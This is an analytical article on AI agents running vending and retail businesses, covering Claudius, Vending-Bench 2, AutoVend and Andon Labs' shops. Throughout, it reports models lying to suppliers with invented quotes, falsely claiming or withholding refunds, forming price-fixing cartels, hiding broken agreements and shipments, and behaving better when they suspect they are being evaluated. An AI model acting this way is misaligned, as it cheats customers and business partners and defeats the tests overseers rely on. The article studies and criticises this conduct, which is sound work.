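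Anthropic could have learned more by keeping one shop unchanged. Once it had two machines in San Francisco, it could have given only one a manager, using the same model and tools for both. It could also take customers' opening requests from the phase-one logs and send them to Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and to Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones. Later messages would be less useful because customers wrote them in response to Claudius, but the opening requests would show whether showing the older model its costs was enough to stop it from underpricing a cube.

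The newspaper trial came closest to a direct comparison of the two phases, since the same journalists used the phase-one set-up for a week and then the phase-two set-up. Both set-ups ended up giving everything away. But the second had a new model and a manager at the same time, and the journalists already had a week's practice by then.

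## What later models did with the same kind of business

Claudius was too generous to make money. By early 2026, Claude models running a similar business in simulation were making thousands of dollars, but they were also lying to suppliers, withholding refunds and fixing prices with rivals. Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs built in 2025 to replace the simulation it had used before phase one.

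### A simulated year with hostile suppliers

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent still starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its machine and finds wholesalers by web search and email. It now runs the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. The score no longer includes unsold stock.

Andon Labs says its real machines inspired the new obstacles. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or attract the agent with one offer and then substitute a worse one. Honest suppliers still bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

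In the prompt, Andon Labs calls the agent "Charles Paxton, an autonomous AI agent" and gives it a job at Vendings and Stuff, which is also the name of Anthropic's office shop. Like Claudius, the agent has a home office, but Andon Labs tells it in the first sentence that it is software.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the test. The table shows selected results, each averaged over several runs.

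| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,514.70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,181.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,936.76 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,017.59 |
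| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Small gaps in the table mean little. Opus 5's average is $245 away from Opus 4.7's, but Andon Labs gives it a margin of $2,094 either way. The balances also exclude the cost of running the models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees for a year's run of $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

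Andon Labs finds that the leading models now work at a steady rate all year, unlike those in the original simulation, and that they get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

### Old mistakes in newer models

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares its mistakes to those of much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. When it competed with other agents, it charged well above their price for a Coke and wrote about "premium positioning" after sales had stopped.

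Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes with names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". Andon Labs suspected that the model was thinking too much. With its reasoning set to "Max", it wrote about five times as much before acting as it did at "High", a lower setting. This text filled its context window, so the software had to replace the history with a summary more than twice as often. The model did much better at "High", though still worse than Opus 4.7.

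That is better evidence that memory matters than the original Vending-Bench gave, because Andon Labs compared the same model at different settings. But lowering the setting also changes how the model thinks, so lost history may not explain the whole difference. The next model, Claude Fable 5, earned about the same at every setting, and well below Opus 4.7.

Its successor Fable 5.2 lost money because it was suspicious. It recognised that it was in a simulation and recalled from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions, and it doubted that its trading partners were real. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It came twelfth. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs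 thinks this reluctance to take risks only partly explains the poor result, and that the model also had trouble remembering things.

Fable 5.2 was right about much of this, since the test's public description warns of dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. Claudius had the opposite problem, acting on an invented disclosure rule and a false claim to speak for a whole department. Neither agent was good at telling which claims to check and which it could safely act on.

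### A stock-control program that beat four models out of five

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared models with methods that shops already use, which a leaderboard of models doesn't do. Each of five models ran 20 simulated vending machines in factories, offices, shops, housing estates and campuses. It began with 40,000 yuan, somewhat under $6,000, and had 180 days. It could choose from 1,372 products, which reached a shared warehouse about three days after it ordered them. Sending someone to restock a machine cost 35 yuan, and selling an expired item brought a fine of 1,000 yuan. The researchers based customers' tastes on the sales records of 99 real machines but had to assume how customers would respond to prices.

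The competitor was a rule-based program with no language model in it. It starts from the newsvendor problem, named after someone who must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many will sell. If *u* is the profit lost on each unit the seller is short, and *o* is the cost of each unit too many, the seller should stock enough to meet demand with probability

*u* / (*u* + *o*).

Suppose a missed sale loses 2 yuan and an unsold drink costs 0.5 yuan (both numbers are invented). The formula gives 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%. If weekly sales average 20 drinks and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, about 24 drinks will be enough in 80% of weeks. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days, tops each machine up to its target every week, and orders early enough to allow for delivery. It picks products by past sales and adjusts prices by trying changes and measuring gross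 profit.

The table compares the results. Net assets are cash plus unexpired stock at cost, and the last column gives the average share of shelf space that held unexpired goods.

| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Shelf space in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32% |
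| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42% |

Each model had three runs. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program every time. The other 12 runs all made money, but none of them beat the program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days. Often the goods were in the warehouse and it hadn't sent anyone to move them.

Several agents repeated mistakes that a spreadsheet would have caught. Kimi K3 placed the same order six times for 21 products, some of which had sold nothing over the whole period. It bought another 80 units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to restock a machine with four items when the machine had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit.

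GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake it had already corrected. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines, and the simulator rejected all four transfers because only three units were left. The agent then sent those three to one machine. On day 168 it tried the same four transfers again and fixed the problem the same way, even though it had a notebook where it could have recorded the lesson.

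Claudius similarly announced the end of discount codes and soon offered them again. But no customer wanted GLM to repeat its mistake, so an agent can evidently abandon a correction without being sycophantic. This is one episode from one run, and Shi and colleagues don't estimate how common such lapses are. They did find that assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs, though conditions also changed over time.

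AutoVend's results are worse for cheap models than for the best ones. It tested every model in the same simulated world, and it did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.1 Sol finished 47% ahead of the program, but cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek's model. The program, which uses arithmetic from the 1950s and can't be talked into a discount, could get a shop owner most of Sol's result.

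### Cartels, false quotes and missing refunds

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Vending-Bench 2. Futurism described this as a major improvement on the agent that had given away a PlayStation at the Wall Street Journal. The comparison is generous to Opus 4.6 because the benchmark's customers are simulated and don't forge board minutes, as people at the Journal did. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 did things nobody had reported of Claudius. It told customers it had refunded them when it hadn't, invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and agreed with competitors to keep prices high.

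The competitors came from Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test in which several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. Sellers who agree not to undercut each other form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, behaved much like Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none, while GPT-5.5 paid them all.

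Earlier Claude models had refused such schemes. Andon Labs quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also used in phase two, reasoning that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Anthropic still found its office shopkeeper too eager to please, so a model can object to cheating and still give in to customers too easily.

Andon Labs did not see Opus 4.8 lie about refunds or try to control a rival. The model still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In one game it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, concluded that the rules allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it refused to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had objected on principle.

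Fable 5, released in June, went back to the earlier pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which Fable 5 proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices.

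In one game, Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it later considered proposing a price agreement, which it thought could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offence, not on how much harm it does, but warns against reading too much into one test.

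In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that were about coordinating was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

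### Broken truces and a week of silence

In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition on a busy San Francisco street, where they emailed each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. It broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

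The truces were agreements to keep prices up, so customers gain when they collapse, and it is odd to hold a broken one against a model. Concealing the breach looks worse. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

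Opus 5 mostly ignored refund requests, whereas Opus 4.6 had promised refunds and then kept the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded $8.54 over the six games, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and effort because it could see no clear penalty. Agents could report misconduct to a management address, but every report got the same automatic reply that management "may or may not" act on it, and nothing happened.

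Three newer models took the test in September, and their behaviour differed again. Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and refused every time, but it still lied to suppliers and denied refunds. In one run, its supplier charged $1.35 for a soda and turned down its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also said the distributor had served it for months, when it had been about three weeks.

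GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and recorded in its notes a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the model's context window or reasoning showed that the model hadn't just misremembered. The company's evidence of lying to suppliers is therefore much stronger than the evidence outsiders have about Claudius's false payment account.

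### Whether dishonesty paid

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. The mistakes that Andon Labs lists, such as paying fraudsters and leaving the machine empty, have nothing to do with honesty, so an agent could earn more by avoiding them and still refuse to invent quotes.

Refunds cost very little. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds, or about $109 a game if that total covers the same six games, and still won the contest. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone. Some news reports, including those by Vending Times and TechRepublic, wrongly present that figure as a record set in this competition.

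GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a model with enough skill at finding suppliers and keeping a machine stocked doesn't need to lie to make money. Andon Labs says it never lied, and when it was tested in September, it had earned more than any other model. Lying did lower individual prices, and Opus 5.5 got 35 cents off a soda that way. But nobody has run the same model with and without permission to lie to see how much those savings add up to over a year.

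### Whether the prompt is an excuse

Andon Labs pushed the agents strongly towards ruthlessness. Its prompt tells them they will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and in the runs with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 it also told them to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. People bluff about rival offers in real negotiations, and honest people lie in board games such as *Diplomacy*. A model that interprets Vending-Bench as such a game may not be inclined to cheat anyone outside it.

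But honest people lie in *Diplomacy* because all the players have agreed to a game of deception, and Andon Labs' prompt contains no such agreement. GPT-5.5 was also under pressure to make a profit, and it quoted its suppliers' real prices. The prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation for why other models lied, and differences in how companies train their models must matter too.

Clearer instructions would probably still help. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI managers treat the AI agents under them. An explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. A business owner could forbid lying to suppliers in one line. The harder problem is that owners can't list everything an agent shouldn't do, so they have to rely on its values for the rest.

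The second excuse is that some models knew, or suspected, that nothing was real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". But under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, the model should act consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, because the consequences may be real (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This is sensible advice, because Claudius ran a real shop on partly false information, and an agent in its position could easily conclude that the customers were fake too.

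Petersson makes a similar point about Opus 5. He argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models can reliably do the same. If he is right, a model that cheats only in simulations may mistake a real business for a simulation and cheat there too.

Models can also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figure fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a model may cheat when it thinks nobody real will suffer and behave well when it thinks its conduct is being graded, and either belief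 makes a simulation a poor guide to how the model would run a real shop.

Anthropic's own audits were more favorable to Opus 5 than Andon Labs' results were. TechFeed notes that Anthropic reported on 25 July that Opus 5 deceived less often than its other recent models. Andon Labs published its results five days later. Both could be right, because most of Anthropic's audit scenarios presumably don't put a model in a year-long contest for money. A low average rate of deception is weak evidence of how a model will behave when deception is useful and nobody punishes it.

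The two settings differ too much to conclude that the agents went from one extreme to the other, from being unable to refuse a customer to being unwilling to refund one. Claudius's customers joked, pleaded and argued with it for weeks, while the simulated ones send an email about a faulty item. The only insistent demand in Vending-Bench 2 is the prompt's instruction to make money. An agent that lies to suppliers to satisfy that demand may be just as compliant as one that hands out discount codes. Finding out whether the newer models can also resist a friendly colleague requires testing them with real people.

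### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs has also had AI agents run businesses larger than an office fridge. Its agent Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, according to Latent Space. The company also has a café in Stockholm, where the stock includes perishable food.

Luna also manages people, which Claudius never did, apart from offering a job it had no authority to give. Luna made a policy on lateness but needed a reminder before it dismissed a worker, much as Claudius failed to apply its own rule on discount codes until somebody raised the subject. The policy may have dropped out of Luna's context window, or Luna may have been lenient for the same reason that Claudius was lenient about prices. A shopkeeper that forgets a pricing rule loses a few dollars, but a manager that enforces its lateness policy only when reminded can dismiss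 one late employee and keep another.

Few figures for the café have been published. The news aggregator Distill Intelligence credits an agent called Mona, apparently the café's manager, with 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (between $4,000 and $5,000). That figure doesn't show whether the café makes a profit after rent, wages and wasted food. Mona has also closed business deals, accepted promotional offers and hosted events for AI agents. It lost money on one event in exchange for what the aggregator calls strategic exposure.

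That last decision illustrates a common criticism of these shops, that they are publicity. Andon Labs sells tests to AI developers, and an AI with a café gets far more attention than a table of scores. The attention also distorts the results. Some customers presumably come because an AI runs the place, and they might not return once the novelty wears off, or visit at all if every café on the street had an AI manager. A profit would therefore be weak evidence that the agent is good at running a café, although a loss despite the extra customers would be fairly strong evidence that it isn't.

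The shops are still useful as a source of problems that nobody would think to simulate. Andon Labs put hostile suppliers and refund demands into Vending-Bench 2 because of what it had learned from its machines, and a dispute about lateness could also become a test. Such incidents are real, but publicity gives the company a reason to tell the funniest stories, so they are a poor guide to how an agent does on an ordinary day.

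### Fifteen web businesses without customers

Andon Labs' newer project, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removes the advantage of a good location. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers online. In December 2026 Andon Labs listed 15 of these businesses, including Santa Picked Up, Same Day Funeral Programs and Shack Atlas. All 15 were losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and ten hadn't sold anything.

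Backlund and Petersson chose vending machines partly because Backlund foresaw that a new web shop would struggle to attract customers. The losses are small, from $18 to $503 each, and many human founders also sell nothing at first. But Vending-Bench 2 provides customers from the first day, so the agent only has to stock what they want at a price they will pay. The thousands of dollars on its leaderboard don't measure whether a model can find customers.
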